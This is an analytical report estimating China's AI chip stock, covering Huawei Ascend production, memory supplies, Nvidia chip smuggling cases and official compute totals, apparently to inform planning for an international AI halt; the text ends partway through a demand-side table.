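When memory is plentiful, die size matters a great deal. Defects are scattered across the wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially with area. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70% yield on a phone processor of 137 square millimeters would get 12% on a die of 800 square millimeters with the same density of defects.

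The same formula gives a yield of about 18% for a 910C die. The logic dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 950 are about 400 square millimeters, so they would yield about 35%, and about 143 of them fit on a wafer. A wafer would provide about 50 working dies, compared with 14 for the 910C. Each 950 has about half an H100's rated performance, but the compute from each wafer would still more than double. An analyst who applied the old yield to the new chip would badly underestimate what SMIC could make.

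### Accounting for the memory

China made very little HBM in 2025. Huawei relied on foreign stacks that Chinese companies had bought before US export controls took effect. The US announced the controls on December 2, 2024 and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the full stockpile at 13 million.

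Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 45 million gigabytes of this memory left at the start of 2026, enough for another 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 208 million gigabytes in 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks, or 166 million. By the start of 2026, Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, the 910C's predecessor, with 64 gigabytes each, and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. Allowing for a 20% loss in packaging, those chips used about 122 million gigabytes.

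A remainder like this is sensitive to small errors in the larger numbers. The same calculation leaves enough for 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stockpile, and 410,000 if it got 90%.

Smuggled memory adds a less certain amount. Analysts noticed sharp increases in the published monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors and suspected them of selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI treats revenue above the earlier baseline as smuggled sales and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues believe this channel closed after SemiAnalysis exposed it.

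The supply of domestic HBM depends as much on when CXMT expands as on how much capacity it adds. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate in December, and that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend. These two assumptions reduce its estimate of 2026 output from domestic HBM by a factor of four.

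Delays on the logic side may be longer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes eight months from wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC starts in June would yield usable chips the following February.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. The 950PR variant uses slower memory than HBM, probably close to the LPDDR found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950DT variant needs HBM. The H100e column below is calculated from Epoch AI's counts and the chips' rated performance.

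| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

### The dies that TSMC made

Many of the logic dies in Huawei's chips came from Taiwan. US rules barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, but Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a front company, Sophgo. Reverse engineering exposed the scheme by showing that dies officially made for Sophgo matched those in the Ascend 910B, according to Blablová and Rahman. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported them to the authorities, and says it complied with all regulations.

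Analysts initially underestimated the number of dies. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-a-Mole* (2024) mentioned "thousands" of wafers and described the volume as low compared with SMIC's own production. A year later, Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. At 80 dies per wafer and TSMC's 90% yield, that would take about 40,000 wafers.

It is also enough for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. By SemiAnalysis' count, Huawei shipped about 610,000 910Bs, with one logic die each, and 700,000 910Cs, with two. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and with 25% lost in packaging, Huawei would have needed about 2.7 million.

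This doesn't prove that SMIC made none of them. Patel and colleagues think it made a substantial number, and that Huawei still had TSMC dies in stock in September 2025. But *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) raises the possibility that TSMC made nearly all of them, and notes that outsiders don't know the split. A count of finished Ascends already includes the TSMC dies, so adding them separately would count them twice, while an estimate based only on SMIC's wafers would leave them out. The split also affects forecasts, because if TSMC supplied most of the dies, the 2024 and 2025 shipments are weak evidence of how many SMIC can make.

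### Evidence from teardowns and equipment purchases

In a teardown, engineers open a finished chip and identify its parts. One teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix. That is good evidence that Huawei was using foreign parts, but a few opened chips can't show what share of production contained them.

In a purported image of the 950PR, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM, which supports Epoch AI's view that the chip uses slower memory. The 950DT's memory is harder to explain. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier, and that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Either CXMT is producing more than outsiders can see or Huawei has another source. A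 teardown of the 950DT could help settle this and so clarify one of the most important inputs in the 2026 estimate.

Purchases of manufacturing equipment put a ceiling on wafer production, since a factory can't process more wafers than its machines allow. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on such equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Huawei is equipping its own factories, so an estimate that covers only SMIC will become less complete as they open. The ceiling is rough because the same machines can make phone processors, and export records can miss machines that reach China through countries that don't control re-exports.

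### Why the published estimates disagree

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, who told Congress that China could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*).

| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
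| US Commerce Department | at most 200,000 | none given |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | under 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Much of the disagreement may be about which chips to count. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, which would exclude any with TSMC dies or Korean memory. An official who wants to know whether export controls are holding back Chinese factories could reasonably use that definition, but it is the wrong one for a halt, because a chip with a Taiwanese die can train a model just as well.

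The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table. Epoch AI relied heavily on SemiAnalysis for its 2025 figure because SemiAnalysis's work was more detailed than the alternatives. McGuire called 800,000 "double the highest public estimates", although Patel and colleagues had published an estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

The estimates for 2026 diverge because Huawei redesigned its product around the HBM shortage. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected domestic HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale. Huawei then planned 750,000 950PRs with slower memory and reserved its HBM for other chips. The two analyses nearly agree on domestic HBM, which Epoch AI expects to support 240,000 950DTs. Most of the remaining difference comes from the 950PR and the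 leftover stockpile.

Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weak confirmation, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a reported Huawei plan. The high estimate is still safer for planning a halt. An official who counted only the chips with domestic HBM would miss about 760,000 of the 880,000 H100e, more than all the AI compute China had legally imported through 2025.

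The product mix could soon change again. Ma (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei had moved its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Forecasts that assume a year of 950s would then use the wrong die size, memory and rating.

### Other Chinese designers

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the homegrown total. ChinaTalk estimated in early 2026 that Chinese designers had supplied about 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. About 200,000 of that came from companies other than Huawei. The largest of these was T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, which supplied 470,000 relatively weak chips equivalent to 70,500 H100e.

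Some of these companies' chips are easier to count because the companies are publicly listed. Cambricon disclosed that it sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 cheap chips for small devices, a number it estimated from the revenue of the division that sells them, leaving about 110,000 AI accelerators. Cambricon's accounts don't give a definitive conversion to H100e, so Epoch AI uses 0.26 per chip, which it bases on a performance figure from a press article and treats as uncertain.

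### Rated and usable performance

Ascend chips seem to fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's chips do, so comparing the two by rated speed probably overstates the Ascends' compute. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested the 910C and found that it had about 60% of an H100's performance, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. At 60%, the 600,000 910Cs that Epoch AI counts for 2025 would equal 360,000 H100e instead of about 460,000.

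DeepSeek's 60% figure could refer to the H100's rated speed or its measured speed. Blablová and Rahman apply it to the rated speed of 989 teraflop/s and conclude that the 910C reached about 593. But they also cite tests in which the H100 itself reached only 700 to 750. If DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the 910C reached only 420 to 450. If 593 is right, the 910C reached about 80% of the H100's measured speed, and its rating doesn't overstate its performance relative to the H100.

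Software causes much of the shortfall. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The 910C also doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trains its models, so DeepSeek has to convert them to run on that chip, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* explains. The 950 series supports the format.

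The rating can understate how well an Ascend runs finished models, as it can for the H20. The 950DT counts as half an H100, but it moves data to and from memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.3. Better software could also bring installed Ascends closer to their ratings without any new hardware for analysts to count, so the rated figure is safer for an official planning a halt.

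## Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the least certain part of any count of the chips in China. The United States bars exports of Nvidia's best chips to China without a license, so no company reports these sales. Outsiders hear about a shipment only when investigators catch someone or a participant talks to a reporter. Analysts have to estimate the total from these known shipments.

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 H100e through 2025, more than the roughly 460,000 that China bought legally. The figure combines two estimates of the same flow. The diversion estimate uses cases in which chips left the legal supply chain outside China, and the resale estimate uses what reporters learned about dealers inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then resold, so the two totals should roughly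 agree.

### Adding up the alleged cases

The diversion estimate starts with twelve publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases supply nearly 90% of that compute. About 141,000 H100e come from allegations about employees of the server maker Supermicro, and another 111,000 come from 50,000 imported chips that were missing from Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's data centers. The other ten cases total about 30,000 H100e, and the smallest involves a college student and six A100s.

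The evidence for these cases varies in strength. Epoch AI's figure of 1,776 H100s for a company called Hao Global comes from a plea deal. The Megaspeed entry is only the difference between two counts. Other entries depend on brokers who described their own deals to journalists and may have exaggerated.

### What the Supermicro case has established

A single indictment accounts for half of the alleged compute. Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send servers to China without a license. The company is not a defendant.

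In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. They allege in the indictment that "most" of the servers went to China, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there.

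The table converts three possible readings to H100e, using Epoch AI's ratio of dollars to compute for the whole case.

| Share assumed to have reached China | Value | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Only the servers in the dated allegation | $510 million | about 29,000 |
| Half of all purchases | $1.25 billion | about 70,000 |
| All purchases | $2.5 billion | about 141,000 |

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027.

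The plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed and that servers reached China. It doesn't show how many, because someone can be guilty of conspiracy whatever the quantity. Liaw's trial may produce better figures. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Ron Patel, 2026) reported that the court had moved it from November to March 2027.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the allegation that the group showed non-working replicas to company auditors and prepared replicas for a Commerce Department check in December 2025. If that is true, a passed inspection is weak evidence that the chips stayed where they were.

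### The detection rate

The detection rate for smuggling is the share of smuggled chips that eventually shows up in a public case. Dividing the observed total by this rate gives an estimate of the total smuggled. With 282,000 H100e observed, a rate of 10% implies 2.8 million, 25% implies 1.1 million, and 80% implies about 350,000.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, influenced by evidence that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment. Investigators who catch a server broker can find years of past sales in the invoices, whereas seizing one boatload of drugs doesn't recover the earlier loads.

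The true rate may be lower, because tax authorities audit people routinely, while export enforcement in Asia is thin. A single US export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025) in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Investigations also take time, so some schemes from 2025 may not be public yet. On the other hand, a few large schemes may account for most of the smuggled chips, and a company that buys billions of dollars of servers is harder to miss than a dealer with 50 chips.

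The detection rate also depends heavily on how investigators search. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. If that is roughly right, procurement records alone reveal well under 0.1% of them.

### Turning a range of guesses into an estimate

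Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, as it does for chip sales, repeatedly drawing the detection rate and other inputs at random. Suppose one draw has a detection rate of 40%, with $1.5 billion of Supermicro servers and 10,000 of the Megaspeed chips reaching China. After a 20% discount for inaccurate reporting, the total is about 270,000 H100e. Another draw might have a detection rate of 15%, $2.2 billion of servers and 45,000 Megaspeed chips, which gives about 1.35 million.

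After many thousands of draws, the analyst sorts the totals. The middle one is the median, and removing the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% interval. The simulation adds no evidence, so more draws won't improve an estimate based on a bad range for the detection rate.

Epoch AI's diversion model gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That median is less than half the result of simple division at 25%, mainly because Epoch AI discounts the allegations before dividing. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips, reached China. It then assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate overall, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%.

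At the midpoints of those ranges, the discount lowers the Supermicro estimate from 141,000 to about 106,000 H100e and the Megaspeed estimate from 111,000 to about 55,000. Adding 30,000 for the other cases gives 191,000, and 80% of that is about 153,000.

| Detection rate | Whole flow, from all 282,000 H100e alleged | Whole flow, from the discounted 153,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
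| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The table includes both 60% and 80% because Epoch AI gives the upper bound for the detection rate as 80% in its main text and 60% in a note. The published results fit 80% somewhat better. Models like this often use a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve whose median is the square root of the product of its two bounds. For bounds of 10% and 60%, the median is 24.5%, as in Epoch AI's note, and dividing 153,000 by it would give about 620,000. For bounds of 10% and 80%, the median is about 28%, which would give about 540,000, close to the published 530,000. Other modeling choices could produce the same match, so this is only weak evidence for 80%.

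The diversion interval's lower bound is below the alleged total because some of the allegations may be false. Epoch AI states that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its diversion model gives a substantial chance that it is lower.

### Estimating the flow from dealers in China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers can look for customers openly, which lets reporters find them.

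Most of the inputs come from Grunewald and Fist. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number by searching Chinese websites. They assumed the true number could be half or double that, and set a range of 38 to 150. They also assumed each distributor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. Epoch AI adopted both ranges for 2024. For 2025, it widened the range for distributors to between 20 and 200, and allowed for larger sales while the United States was blocking the H20.

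Middle values from the 2024 ranges, 75 dealers and about 1,570 chips per dealer, give about 118,000 chips sold in a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000. Multiplying the two lowest values gives fewer than 8,000 chips, while multiplying the two highest gives 1.8 million.

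Sales per dealer are the weaker of the two inputs. Grunewald and Fist's tally of news reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, the bottom of the range they used. They went higher because reporters had documented single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may never talk to reporters. That is reasonable, but if 200 were the right average, 75 dealers would sell only 15,000 chips a year.

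Epoch AI's resale model assumes that dealers' sales vary partly together, through a factor shared across the market, and partly independently. Giving every dealer the same randomly chosen volume would make the range for the total too wide, while choosing each volume independently would make it too narrow because high and low sellers would cancel out. The model's median estimate is about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

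Direct evidence from the market suggests a large trade but can't narrow that interval much. Grunewald and Fist found 57 online listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives about 98,000 chips. Some listings are probably fake, several dealers may be advertising the same stock, and the biggest sales probably never appear online.

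The Financial Times reported that dealers sold at least $1 billion of restricted chips in the three months after the United States blocked the H20. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. The conversion has to use Chinese resale prices, which can be one and a half to two times what the server maker charges. Using the price per chip implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro figures would give a higher count of about 32,000. Nvidia told the newspaper that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*.

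### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI averages the draws from its two models, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities.

| Estimate, through 2025 | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Averaging pulls the combined median closer to the resale figure, even though diversion has more weight. Both models occasionally produce very high totals, and one high draw raises an average more than one low draw lowers it. For example, the average of 200,000 and 2 million is 1.1 million.

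Averaging also narrows the interval, because the result is very low only when both models draw low values. That is justified if the two models' errors are unrelated, but they are probably partly related, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in Epoch AI's list of resale evidence, and the $1 billion of chips in the Financial Times report may include servers from the Supermicro case. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the combined interval.

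### CNAS, ChinaTalk and the question of independence

Estimates of smuggling have risen quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Less than two years later, Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk started its own simulation for 2025 from that figure. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS estimate to H100e.

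| Period | Earlier estimate, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Through 2025 | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's total through 2025 is higher than the sum of the two rows above it because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100 equivalent, while Epoch AI's conversion allows for some of them being weaker A100s.

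Much of the remaining disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e, but its chip count is only 23% higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined. Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report are evidence that Blackwells made up a large share.

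The three estimates are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they are not independent. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for dealers and sales. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also both drew on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment. If Grunewald and Fist assumed too many chips per dealer, the error affects all three totals. Epoch AI's diversion model is the most independent part, and its main weakness is the guess about the detection rate.

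The CNAS model may also give too much weight to small dealers. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75% chance to small dealers being the only major route in 2024, 20% to a combination of small dealers and low- to mid-tier Asian cloud companies that place large orders and forward part of what they buy, and 5% to their whole framework being wrong. The two largest cases on Epoch AI's list each involve one company with billions of dollars of purchases. If those allegations are broadly true, researchers can learn little about where most of the compute came from by counting dealers that advertise online.

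Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on the number of dealers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 comparison of mirror trade data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to compute, a gap of $3.2 billion would equal about 180,000 H100e. This one route would then account for the low end of the diversion interval, which makes the lowest national totals less plausible. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the gap could include ordinary servers or differences in record-keeping. An analyst also can't add the gap to the list of cases, since some of the same servers may be in both.

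### How new cases should change the estimate

Prosecutors have brought more cases since April 2026. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over alleged illegal exports. At eight chips per server, the case covers about 1,040 chips, or roughly 2,600 H100e.

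In October, the Department of Justice announced charges in a larger American case, against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). At the Supermicro ratio, $300 million of servers would be about 17,000 H100e. In December, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* compared five American prosecutions. The charges in all of these cases remain allegations unless a defendant has pleaded guilty.

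Adding the Taiwanese and Californian cases to Epoch AI's list would raise the observed total by about 20,000 H100e. The estimate of the whole flow probably should not rise by four times as much, as it would at a fixed detection rate of 25%. If the shipments happened before 2026, they belong to the undetected smuggling that the model already includes, and discovering them should raise the detection rate too. If they happened in 2026, they fall outside the period that Epoch AI estimated.

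A single discovery can change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro indictment to 312,000 afterward, although the sales described in the indictment had already taken place. The estimate would have risen less if the model had allowed enough for large undiscovered schemes.

### Using the estimate in a halt

An official planning a halt could use these studies to estimate roughly how many chips were smuggled, but would learn very few of their locations. The cases mostly identify sellers, brokers and front companies, and often don't show which data centers received the chips. Some of the chips are probably in small installations, since one dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. ChinaTalk also doubts how much of the smuggled hardware works in large clusters, because Nvidia wouldn't service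 it. That would limit its use for training the largest models, but small groups of chips can still run trained models.

Owners who hid their purchases from the United States may have less reason to hide the chips from Beijing. If China's government joined a halt, it could order these owners to register their chips, and foreign inspectors would have to judge whether the register was complete. The 90% interval for smuggled compute runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, so a declaration of 400,000 could be complete or could omit more than a million.

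## Checking the total against official figures and demand

ChinaTalk's median figures for AI chips in China are about 460,000 H100e legally imported, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 produced domestically, for a total of 1.8 million. An analyst can check this total without counting chips by comparing it with the national total that China's government publishes, or with a rough estimate of how many chips the country needs, based on the amount of work that Chinese AI models and users generate.

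### China's official totals

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing power", meaning the capacity of AI chips rather than ordinary servers. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports a total of 788 exaflop/s at the end of June 2025, and *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the precision as 16-bit. Dividing the total by the H100's 16-bit rating of 989 teraflop/s gives about 0.8 million H100e.

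In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported a much higher total of 1,882 exaflop/s. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister, announced the figure at a press conference on April 21 as the total for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) published the same total and gave the precision as 16 bits. The total equals about 1.9 million H100e.

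| End of | Official total, exaflop/s | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.1 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The newest total, 2,592 exaflop/s for September 2026, comes from an October press conference covered by Zhou and Zhao (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. Officials said capacity had grown 146% over the previous year, which implies the figure for September 2025. The December total comes from a different agency, the National Data Administration, and was reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was still using the September 2026 total on November 24, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%*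 (2026). The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflop/s (about 9.9 million H100e), according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

The official March figure of 1,882 exaflop/s was about 5% higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's AI compute, 1.8 million H100e. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of the South China Morning Post article, got its much larger ratio by comparing the figure with the combined score of China's machines on the TOP500 list, which does not measure AI compute. The article itself converts the figure to between 120 and 230 exaflop/s at the list's 64-bit precision, which cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730. Even these ratios are probably too high, because the conversion assumes that AI chips keep at least a sixteenth of their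 speed at 64 bits, while the H20, China's most common legal import, keeps less than a hundredth.

### Precision, old chips and double counting

Most official announcements don't state the numerical precision. If the March total were in 8-bit arithmetic, it would equal only 950,000 H100e. The same would be true if operators had reported the doubled ratings that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which half the numbers are zero. The total cannot be in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, because the H100 performs about 67 teraflop/s at that precision. At that rate, 1,882 exaflop/s would equal 28 million H100e, while the whole world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data.

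Officials seem to have changed the precision at some point. A Fujian provincial government page (2025) puts the official total at 90 exaflop/s for the end of 2024. Growth from 90 to 788 in six months would have required about 700,000 H100e of new chips, more than China had ever imported legally. A report by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur gave 725.3 exaflop/s for 2024, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *China’s computing capacity projected to grow by over 40 percent annually*. That is eight times the official figure and consistent with 788 six months later. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit ratings would explain a gap of about that size. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported growth of 177% for the year to June 2026. Working back from that growth rate gives 788 for June 2025, so the ministry treats all figures since mid-2025 as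 one series.

Older totals are also confusing because they combine AI chips with ordinary servers. A Chinese white paper translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, put the country's computing power at 135 exaflop/s in 2020, of which AI chips supplied a little over 40%. Provincial figures are also hard to use. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) lists 65.51 exaflop/s of intelligent computing at the end of 2025 but doesn't state the precision. If the figure assumes 16-bit precision, it is 4% of the national total. If Jiangsu still used the older convention, its real share could be several times larger.

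The official total may include chips older than the A100, where the supply-side count begins, but these add relatively little compute. Nvidia's V100, a data-center chip from 2017, is rated at 125 teraflop/s for 16-bit operations, so 100,000 of them would add only about 13,000 H100e. Old chips are more of a problem when they have failed or been retired but are still counted. ChinaTalk's count doesn't subtract burned-out chips either.

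Double counting could have a larger effect. A cloud company may own a cluster in a telecom operator's building, and both may report it. Local governments also have a motive to report high figures, because Beijing encourages them to build ahead of demand and subsidizes construction. If a fifth of the September 2026 total were duplicates, the true figure would be 2.1 million H100e instead of 2.6 million. The announcements don't explain how the total was calculated, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes duplicates.

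The official total's growth in late 2025 is a reason for caution because it exceeded the estimated supply from Huawei and smuggling. Between June and December the total rose by 802 exaflop/s, or about 810,000 H100e. Huawei's output for all of 2025 was equivalent to a little over 500,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling that year is 480,000. Half a year's supply from both sources would be about 500,000, well short of the official increase. Operators may have spent those months installing chips they had bought earlier, or the ministry may have begun counting data centers it had previously missed. According to Tao, IDC had expected only 1,037 exaflop/s by the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028. The official total had nearly reached the 2028 figure by September 2026.

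It is also unclear whether the totals include smuggled chips. Operators may report them to the ministry or leave them out in case the report becomes public. If the December total excluded all of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled, China would have had nearly 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025.

### Estimating compute from the work it does

A demand-side estimate starts with the AI work that the compute is used for. ChinaTalk published one in spring 2026, a day after its supply-side count, and kept the two calculations separate until both were finished. The demand-side estimate covers training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests).

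ChinaTalk estimates that China's inference work would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. The largest category, at 50,000, is businesses that connect their own software to a model. ChinaTalk bases that figure on data from the United States. OpenAI disclosed that about 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens a year (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and that about 9,000 each used more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to about 290 trillion tokens a year. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, so this would occupy about 41,000 H100e all year. It reaches 50,000 by adding a rough allowance for OpenAI's competitors and assuming that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones.

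Recommendation systems for video and shopping apps account for another 30,000 H100e. Surveillance, military and industrial uses account for 45,000, the figure ChinaTalk is least confident in. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, and nobody outside the country knows how much of their footage is processed on data-center chips. There is also almost no public evidence of military use, so demand-side estimates are least reliable for the compute that owners would be most likely to conceal.

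ChinaTalk bases its training estimate on DeepSeek's disclosure that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. It multiplies this by 1.5 because it suspects Chinese developers of understating their compute. It then adds up assumed training programs for five large companies, ten smaller ones and five state or military organizations, along with failed runs and experiments. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, about 71 times the adjusted figure for V3. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, so the work needs about 128,000 H100e.

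| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference work at any moment | sum of the workloads | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
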